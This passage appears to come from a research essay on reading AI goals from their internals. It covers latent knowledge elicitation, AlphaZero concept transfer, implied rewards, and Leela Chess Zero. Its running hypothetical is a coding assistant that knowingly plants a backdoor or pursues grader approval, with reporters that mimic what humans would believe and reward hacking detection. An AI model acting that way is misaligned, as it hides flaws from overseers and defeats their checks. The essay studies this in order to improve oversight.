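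The descriptions may also add little to what an investigator could learn from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarise their input. But Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. In that case, the descriptions revealed information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

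### Predicting what the model would do differently

Saying that the coding assistant is pursuing the grader's approval partly means predicting that it would write different code if the grader's criteria changed. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simple prediction of this kind. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one more in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a second language model read a description of Qwen's activations and judged whether the square had caused the mistake. The researchers could check this judgement by removing the square and asking the question again.

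Performance on this test stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, an investigator would have to change the grader's criteria and see what the assistant writes, using the descriptions mainly to decide which changes to try.

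## Internal concepts that people do not have

Probes, feature names and natural language autoencoders all rely on human categories at some point. Suppose the coding assistant judges its million-line program partly by a property that programmers have never noticed. Nobody would think to train a probe for it. A feature might respond to it, but whoever named the feature would probably choose the nearest familiar idea, such as "error handling". That name would be wrong in the cases where the assistant's judgement differs from a programmer's.

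### Why a system might have unfamiliar concepts

A system can outperform people by calculating more, by using familiar ideas in new ways, or by learning something that people don't know. A chess program that wins only because it examines more moves could be using only human concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the other two cases. Its best-known example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

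*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. Training changes a network's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, whereas people extend their understanding through arguments and experiments that they can follow. Some ideas may be easier to reach by one process than by the other. For instance, it might be much easier to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

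Much of what a superhuman AI system learns may be familiar to people. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Any unfamiliar concepts probably exist alongside these.

### Two reporters that agree on every case people can check

Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people approve plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast video would look just as good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, another part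 of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The person is right on every training case, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If some labels are wrong, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

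A reporter for the coding assistant would have the same problem. Reviewers could train it on short programs they fully understand and then ask whether the million-line program contains a backdoor. If the assistant had knowingly put one in, a direct translator would answer yes, but a human simulator would answer no because the reviewers wouldn't have found it.

If a trusted person planned the tampering and labeled the results, the labels would be correct even in cases that fool an observer. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a very thorough person, and it would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could first teach people more physics, but the system might learn faster than the assistants could explain. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the changes to a person's picture of the world that would most improve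 its predictions. In the worst case, the improved picture would contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and the person could no longer answer the question.

Researchers could constrain the reporter instead of improving the labels. Since a human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state, one idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with that state. In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, so its answers would vary a great deal without being more honest.

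Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails, so these worst-case arguments don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Some experiments are encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers on prompts that included it, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). So a model's activations can contain the right answer while its output is wrong. But the researchers knew the right answers, and the experiment did not involve concepts that people lack.

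*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind applies, and then asking it in deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The method's success depends on how the model extrapolates. The model might learn what "ideal" means, or it might imitate the best evaluator in its training data, and its behavior would be the same on every training example either way.

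### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in one layer's activations and that it helps explain why the search prefers one line of play to another. For each position, they took the line that the search chose and several inferior lines that it rejected, and solved

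$$\min_{v}\; \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t, j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 1 in the chosen line and 1 and 2 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1, so it satisfies the condition. If a line is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, a vector of zeros also satisfies every condition, so the working version presumably requires the chosen line's score to be higher by some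 margin.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports tests of the method on concepts that already have names. For themes from a standard collection of strategy puzzles, the inequalities held in 92% of unseen examples at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body. For concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish, they held in 76%. Shifting the activations along a strategic theme's vector also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these directions affect its play.

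To find new concepts, the researchers used positions on which the final version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version preferred different moves. They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfied its inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. Students learned more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They also did better on random positions, so the prototypes taught some general chess skill as well as the concept.

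The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, ran them all through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then measured how well $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct a concept:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

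The first term is the error with directions $u_i^{\text{human}}$ from human games, and the second is the error with directions $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if the difference was positive for every value of $k$ tested. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The score measures novelty in games rather than novelty to people, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

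### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

According to the preprint, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on puzzles about three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. The researchers asked them to spend two hours on the first set, one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and two hours on a new set about the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the grandmaster's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

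| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept is treated as one data point, these results give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still not due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

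In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster did so immediately. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about 26% of the time, so results for a single concept are weak evidence that the lesson helped.

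The study had no control group. No grandmaster attempted the second set without the lesson, or after studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The gains could therefore come partly from practice, from easier puzzles in the second set, or from learning that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but think that players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They used random positions as a comparison when teaching the student networks, and could have done the same with half of the grandmasters, although a test with only four people would not have shown much.

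The filters also limit what we can conclude about oversight from the study. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and the method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in one layer. Many of the rejected candidates were probably useless or already known, but some may have been too hard for the earlier version to learn. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some machine concepts, but it does not measure how many they cannot learn.

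People could learn a concept without being able to say what it was. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, or to say exactly what the puzzles for the bishop concept had in common. They did find statistical links between that concept and two familiar ones, control of space and recapturing pieces. An investigator who named it "space" would have described part of it but left out the provoked weakness and the queen sacrifice.

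An observer could easily misread AlphaZero's goal even in chess, where people know what its training rewarded. In one puzzle, a drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have kept playing without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, because it assumes an equally strong opponent. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that AlphaZero was cautious or wanted the game to end.

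### Human concepts across the layers of a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to recognise six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, from the activations in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. In the early layers, the best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the network moves from human concepts to "alien" ones as it processes a position.

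A simpler explanation is that the later layers prepare the choice of move, which no longer requires a separate record of who controls the centre. Low accuracy shows that a probe could not find the human concept, but it doesn't show that another concept replaced it. The probes may also have had too few examples, since the puzzle collection has only about 100 positions for each theme. The most flexible of the three probes, a small neural network that read all the tokens together, performed worst, at 57% to 67% on ordinary chess. With enough data, it should have done at least as well as the simpler probes.

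The AlphaZero results also count against a general rule that human concepts fade with depth. Schut and colleagues' vectors for themes in the same puzzle collection still worked 92% of the time at layer 19. However, their test compared chosen and rejected lines of play, whereas Lomasov and colleagues compared positions with and without a concept. Neither study shows whether stronger networks have fewer human concepts, because that would require comparing networks of different strengths rather than layers within one network.

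Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. A probe that works on familiar positions can therefore be less reliable on unfamiliar ones. The same could happen with a probe for security flaws if the assistant began writing programs in a new style.

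### Having the system teach its concepts

If people can learn unfamiliar concepts from examples, they might learn them better in conversation with a model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should keep track of what a person understands, offer explanations and exercises just beyond that level, and correct misunderstandings over many turns. The model could also use new words for its concepts. Researchers have added words to a model's vocabulary for its own version of a concept, such as what it counts as a "good" answer, so that people can discuss that version without confusing it with their own.

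We can test whether a person has learned a machine's concept by asking them to apply it to new cases. Kim and colleagues write a concept as a function $f(x, y) = c$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ an output and $c$ the value the machine assigns. The person sees a new $x$, and perhaps $y$, and predicts $c$. For example, if the concept were a kind of weakness in code, reviewers could study the assistant's examples and then predict which of 50 new modules the assistant would mark as weak. When nobody can compute $f$, they suggest testing whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning at chess.

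A system that knows more than its students could teach them a simplified version of a concept and choose exercises on which that version works. Investigators can reduce this risk by choosing the test cases themselves and, if the concept is a direction in the activations, by calculating $c$ from the activations instead of asking the system. But a person can still pass the test by learning a familiar idea that usually gives the same answer as the concept. This is the translator problem, with the person in place of the reporter. The most useful test cases would be those where the familiar idea and the machine's concept give different answers, and people may not know enough to find them.

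The system may also be unable to explain itself. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who can't state the grammar of their language. They also warn that dialogue depends on cooperation and may be the wrong tool for finding deception. For that, they recommend examining the network directly. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers change its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it might not expect. They report no experiments on this proposal.

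### Training an AI interpreter

Another response is to give the work to a specialised AI system. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends training an assistant on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding which neurons to switch off to stop a behaviour. Researchers can check the assistant's answers by running the intervention, so they can generate large amounts of training data without understanding the network themselves. An assistant trained this way could become better than any person at predicting a particular network's behaviour, even if that network was superhuman.

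The essay describes an early version called Predictive Concept Decoders, which learns to use a model's activations to predict what the model will do. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on.

If the interpreter also knows more than its users, the translator problem returns. The encoder and decoder could rely on a concept that predicts behaviour very well but has no human equivalent. Someone would still have to name the concept, and a wrong name would not make the predictions less accurate. Scoring interventions by their effects also works only for effects that someone can measure. Researchers can check whether switching off a neuron changes the code the assistant writes, but may be unable to tell whether the new code is safer.

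The essay proposes rewarding the interpreter for explanations that help people, for instance by having it make claims that people can test. Because people are slow, another language model could stand in for them during training. But an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, especially if it depends on knowledge that both models have and the person lacks. A reward based on real people could also favour simplified explanations that improve their scores on the test questions but leave out what they find hard to learn.

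Existing interpreters also have trouble separating a network's knowledge from their own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that, like activation oracles, answer questions about a model's activations. The questions were factual, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama as both the model under study and the interpreter, the better method averaged 64% correct, the same as a copy of Llama that saw only the original text. With Ministral in both roles, the text-only copy did better, at 68% against 61%.

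As with activation oracles, the interpreters may only have recovered the input text. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct that text from the activations, and a copy of Llama that saw only the reconstruction did about as well as the better interpreter on most of the tasks. They then tested interpreters whose knowledge differed from that of the model under study. When the interpreter knew something the model did not, it made up answers from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that interpreters may be able to describe what a model adds to its input only when the two models know similar things. An interpreter for a superhuman system might therefore need to know nearly as much as that system.

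## Comparing the reward model with the system it judges

When the reward model and the policy favour the same answer, investigators learn little about what the policy is pursuing. Cases where the policy chooses an answer that the reward model ranks lower are more informative, because the disagreement needs an explanation.

### From a disagreement to an explanation

The million-line program will need a function that checks passwords. Suppose investigators collect 20 versions of this function, have the reward model rank them, and calculate how likely the assistant is to write each one. The reward model ranks version A first, but the assistant is more likely to write version B. Version B takes slightly longer to reject a password whose first letters are correct, so an attacker could work out the correct password letter by letter.

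The reward model may be wrong, so auditors should examine both versions. A rubric from a method such as ARGO may help them see why the reward model preferred A. If A really is safer, the assistant may have misjudged B, been unable to write A, or favoured something other than security.

These explanations make different predictions. If the assistant misjudged B, a probe for such leaks should detect nothing in its activations for B, though it detects leaks in functions the assistant correctly criticises. If the assistant lacked the ability, it should fail to write A even when a user asks for that approach. If it favoured something else, such as short code, its activations should represent B as less secure, and intervening on whatever it favoured should change its choice. Behaviour alone often can't separate these cases. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may keep failing at a task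 because it is incapable rather than uninterested, so their grid-world study compared wrong moves with a decoded map.

### Estimating a policy's implied reward

The probability that the assistant writes a given version of a response is a poor guide to what training taught it to prefer, because language models give common phrasing a high probability whether or not it was rewarded. Investigators can correct for this by comparing the assistant's probabilities with those of the reference policy, the frozen copy from before reinforcement learning.

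Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution to the usual training objective, in which $\beta$ sets the price of drifting from the reference:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

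$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the policy's implied reward. If two answers each start with a probability of 0.5 and end training at 0.8 and 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their implied rewards are $0.1 \times \ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.05$ and $0.1 \times \ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.09$, a gap of about 0.14 in favour of the first.

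The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. Implied rewards, like a reward model's scores, are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences that a Bradley–Terry model predicts nor the best policy.

The reference model's probabilities can reverse which answer the implied reward favours. Suppose the two answers had started at 0.9 and 0.1 and ended at the same 0.8 and 0.2. The policy still writes the first answer four times as often, but the implied reward now favours the second by about 0.08, because training doubled its probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reference term essential for this reason. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes setting every reference probability to 1 when the reference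 model is unavailable. In this example, that would favour the first answer by 0.14, even though training encouraged the second.

The formula is exact only if training has made the policy optimal for a single reward under this objective. Training usually ends before the policy is optimal, and developers often combine several stages and rewards. The investigator also needs the right $\beta$. With a value of 1 instead of 0.1, the probabilities in the first example would imply a reward gap of 1.39, although the order of the answers would stay the same.

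Even a perfect calculation would describe only what training changed. If the reference assistant left a backdoor in 30% of its programs and training didn't affect this habit, backdoors would have the same implied reward as clean code. The calculation is also noisy for long programs, because the logarithm of a program's probability is a sum over all its tokens. Independent random differences of about 0.01 per token would add up to about 32 over ten million tokens, while a fourfold preference for one security decision would contribute only 1.39. Investigators would do better to compare versions of a program that differ in one small part.

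### Estimating it from samples

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate an implied reward without access to any probabilities. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference, and train a separate network to score the trained policy's answer highest. Answers that are typical of the trained policy but rare in the reference get high scores, so the network learns to approximate the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer.

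They tested this on policies trained from Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The reconstructed reward agreed with the real one on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs of answers. The rank correlations ran from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its detailed results give it as the maximum.) With GPT-4 as the judge, new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original policies, so the reconstructions captured most of what training had changed.

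Such reconstructions would be less useful for finding rare disagreements. Suppose a policy's preferences depart from its reward model's in 10 of 1,000 comparisons, and the reconstruction is right about the policy 86% of the time. It would flag about 150 comparisons as departures, but only about nine would be real. Investigators could narrow the list by examining the largest gaps first or reading the policy's internals on the flagged cases.

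Beigi and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features, then looked for features that contributed unusually large amounts on known examples of reward hacking. The total contribution of these features separated hacked answers from others fairly well, with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. But finding these features requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know roughly what the policy is doing wrong.

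### Three rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify a unique reward, because a transformation called potential-based shaping can change the reward without changing which behaviour is optimal.

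Give every state $s$ of a task an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Then add to the reward for each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole task, each potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If finished states have a potential of zero, the total for every route from the same start changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

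A coding agent can either write tests before finishing a program or skip them. The table lists three reward functions for this choice, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → write tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write tests → finish | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Start → skip tests | 0 | 20 | −4 |
| Skip tests → finish | 6 | −14 | 0 |
| Total with tests | 10 | 10 | 0 |
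| Total without tests | 6 | 6 | −4 |

Writing tests scores 4 points more than skipping them under all three rewards, so an agent that plans perfectly will always write them. Reward 2 comes from assigning a potential of 20 to the state reached by skipping tests. An investigator who inferred Reward 2 might report that the agent loves skipping tests, although the agent would lose those 20 points at the next step.

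Reward 3's potentials are the best totals the agent can still earn from each state under Reward 1. This makes Reward 3 the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Yu and colleagues describe a method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, that recovers the advantage. The investigator would learn from it that skipping tests lowers the agent's best achievable total by 4 points, but not whether the agent objects to skipping tests or only to the worse program that follows.

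This ambiguity is mostly harmless for a perfect planner, which would behave the same way under all three rewards even if the actions started leading to different states. But an agent that considered only the next step would skip the tests under Reward 2 and write them under Reward 3.

The more serious ambiguity is between rewards that agree in every case the investigator has seen but disagree elsewhere. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that had learned to run to the right seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved the coin away from the right end of the level.

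### What behaviour can establish

Researchers usually make the inverse problem solvable by assuming something about how the agent chooses. If they assume only that its behaviour is optimal, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is equally good under that reward. Maximum-entropy methods, which Yu and colleagues also describe, assume that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A reward of zero then fits only an agent that acts at random. The formula for the implied reward rests on the same assumption, with the reference policy in place of random behaviour.

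The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about how the system's choices reflect its values. An assistant that writes the safer password function 80% of the time might value security moderately, or value it highly and make mistakes. A model that assumes the assistant never makes mistakes would treat every choice of the less safe function as a preference.

Arghal and colleagues review what researchers have proved about this problem. In the most encouraging result, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. Their proof assumes that the agent sees its whole situation, chooses optimally and carries its goal perfectly into new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments freely. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. More recently, Bellot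 and colleagues proved that gaps between an agent's internal picture of the world and the real world strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes a library function is secure writes the same code as one that knows about the flaw and doesn't care.

Some researchers try to measure the remaining uncertainty. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) recovered rewards from language models trained to avoid toxic text and found that more than one reward function could explain the data. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over possible objectives, narrows it with successive rounds of evidence, and identifies prompts where the inferred objective is unreliable. This shows the uncertainty that a single estimate would hide. But additional behaviour can only rule out rewards inconsistent with it, so the distribution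 may become narrow on ordinary prompts while two very different objectives for unusual ones remain equally likely.

### Which ambiguities internal evidence could remove

Internal readings are most useful for separating an agent's goals from its beliefs and abilities, as with the password function. They could also help distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training, provided that the network represents those goals separately. An investigator could change one representation and see whether the agent's choices change accordingly. A test case in which the goals conflict, as with the coin, is simpler and more convincing when someone can build one. Internal evidence matters more when nobody knows how to build such a test, or when the assistant might recognise it.

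Internal evidence probably won't distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2 for a perfect planner, but investigators don't need to distinguish them. Readings of a system's internals might matter if it has limited foresight, because how it spreads value over intermediate steps affects what it does.

### A chess network that overrides winning moves

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the closest existing test of this procedure, on Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a network with a search. The network's policy head assigns a probability to every legal move, and its value head predicts a win, draw or loss. The engine plays the move that the search visits most, and the policy head is trained to predict how the search will distribute its visits.

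Researchers already knew that the network looks ahead without any search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that the network solves and patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, carried information from that square back to the first move's destination.

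*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of the network looking ahead to the fifth move and fainter signs of it looking ahead to the seventh. Disrupting the squares involved in one line of play often led the network to choose an alternative line, so it seems to consider more than one line. The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Probes also detected information about the opponent's replies where patching showed no clear effect on the network's choice.

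Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to read a complete set of move probabilities from each of the network's 15 layers. They called a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They excluded easy puzzles and required the network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move, which left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

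In one forgotten puzzle, the player can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of 61.5% at layer 12 and 54.1% at layer 13, but only 28.7% at the output, where a losing capture gets 63.7%. Given the position after each move, the network's value head estimates a 100% chance of winning for the sacrifice and 0.3% for the capture. An investigator who inferred a reward from the output probabilities alone would conclude that the network valued the capture above checkmate.

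The table shows how often each signal favours the winning move across the forgotten puzzles.

| Signal | Favours the winning move |
|---|---|
| Policy output | 0% (by definition) |
| Policy read from the layer before the output | 43.7% |
| Policy output, steered against safety | 71.7% |
| Value head, comparing the positions after the two moves | 97.0% |
| Engine, searching up to 2,048 positions | 99.1% |
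| Search that produces the policy's training target | 99.4% |

### Inability, misjudgement or a preference for safety

Inability explains little here, but luck could explain some of the correct moves found in intermediate layers. These layers play much worse than the full network, and there are so many that one could land on the right move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead. Probes could identify the third move of the winning line in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The researchers then took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was clearly active and the winning move led just before the last layer. When they cut the connection that carries information back from the third move, the winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut every other connection in the same attention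 head. Look-ahead therefore produced some of these solutions, and the researchers regard 29.9% as a lower bound because the information can take other routes.

The 97.0% figure understates how much misjudgement explains, because it comes from running the value head on positions after each move. In the puzzle position, where the policy has to choose, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% and rates a loss as more likely than a win. After the winning move, the average rises to 75.6%. So the value head identifies most of these wins only once the move has been played. The coding assistant might similarly detect a flaw in a function only after writing it.

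The evidence for a competing preference comes from steering. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To measure what each layer favours, Sandmann and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s_m$ is the position after that move, and $c$ is a quantity such as king safety, taken from an older chess program. If a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 20, the result is +1. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

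The researchers then steered the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the steering strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, and the steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions recovered far fewer. Simply favoring captures and checks would also solve many puzzles, so they tested how closely each concept tracked such moves. Three of the four safety concepts, including opponent threats, worked better than this tracking predicted.

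This is good evidence that a tendency toward safe play contributes to the errors, though steering did more than remove an override. In the separate collection, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and it failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Some of the 71.7% may therefore come from making the network more aggressive in positions chosen because aggression wins.

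### Which signal shows what the network pursues

Of the three signals, the intermediate layers are the weakest guide to a goal. They show that the network ranked a move highly partway through its computation. But the last layer before the output finds only 76.7% of the moves in the solved puzzles, so the final layer usually improves the network's choice. Treating an earlier layer's top move as the network's true goal would ignore the corrections that make it play well.

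The value head predicts results and doesn't choose moves, although it looks more like a goal because it measures progress toward winning. When the policy plays without search, nothing compares the values of the positions that the possible moves lead to. The value head is also an imperfect stand-in for a reward model. It shares every transformer layer with the policy, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A separately trained judge might have rated the puzzle position as winning.

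The move shows what the policy does. The pattern across thousands of moves, together with steering, supports the modest claim that the policy leans toward safety even when safety loses. This does not settle whether such a stable preference counts as an intention. The training target is evidence that training did not reward safety for its own sake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. Leaning toward safety probably helped the network match the search in ordinary positions, then carried over to rare positions where playing safe fails.

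The answer also depends on whether "the system" means the policy alone or the full engine, which adds search. Without search, the policy is rated 2268 in the researchers' tournament and between 2099 and 2306 against other programs on the website Lichess, well below the best human players and far below the full engine. The engine plays the winning move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a search budget of 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. Given enough search, the superhuman system behaves as if it is trying to win, and the apparent preference for safety nearly disappears from its choices. Even an accurate description of the policy would therefore have been a poor description of the engine.

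A coding assistant may have nothing that corrects it this thoroughly. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's search with reasoning-model training, which samples several complete attempts at a problem and reinforces those that reach a correct answer. Training can reinforce only the attempts the model makes. If the assistant had a 0.1% chance of trying version A of the password function on each attempt, and training sampled 16 attempts at a time, A would appear in about 1.6% of those sets. The assistant could keep writing B even if the reward model ranked A first throughout training, because training had almost never compared the two.

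## Deciding whether an internal state is an intention

Suppose the coding assistant keeps writing the less secure password function, and investigators find a feature in its activations that causes this. They could still disagree about whether the assistant intends to leave the flaw in. Their disagreement would be partly about the evidence and partly about what it takes for a system to have an intention, which philosophers were debating long before anyone could look inside a neural network.

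### Prediction or cause

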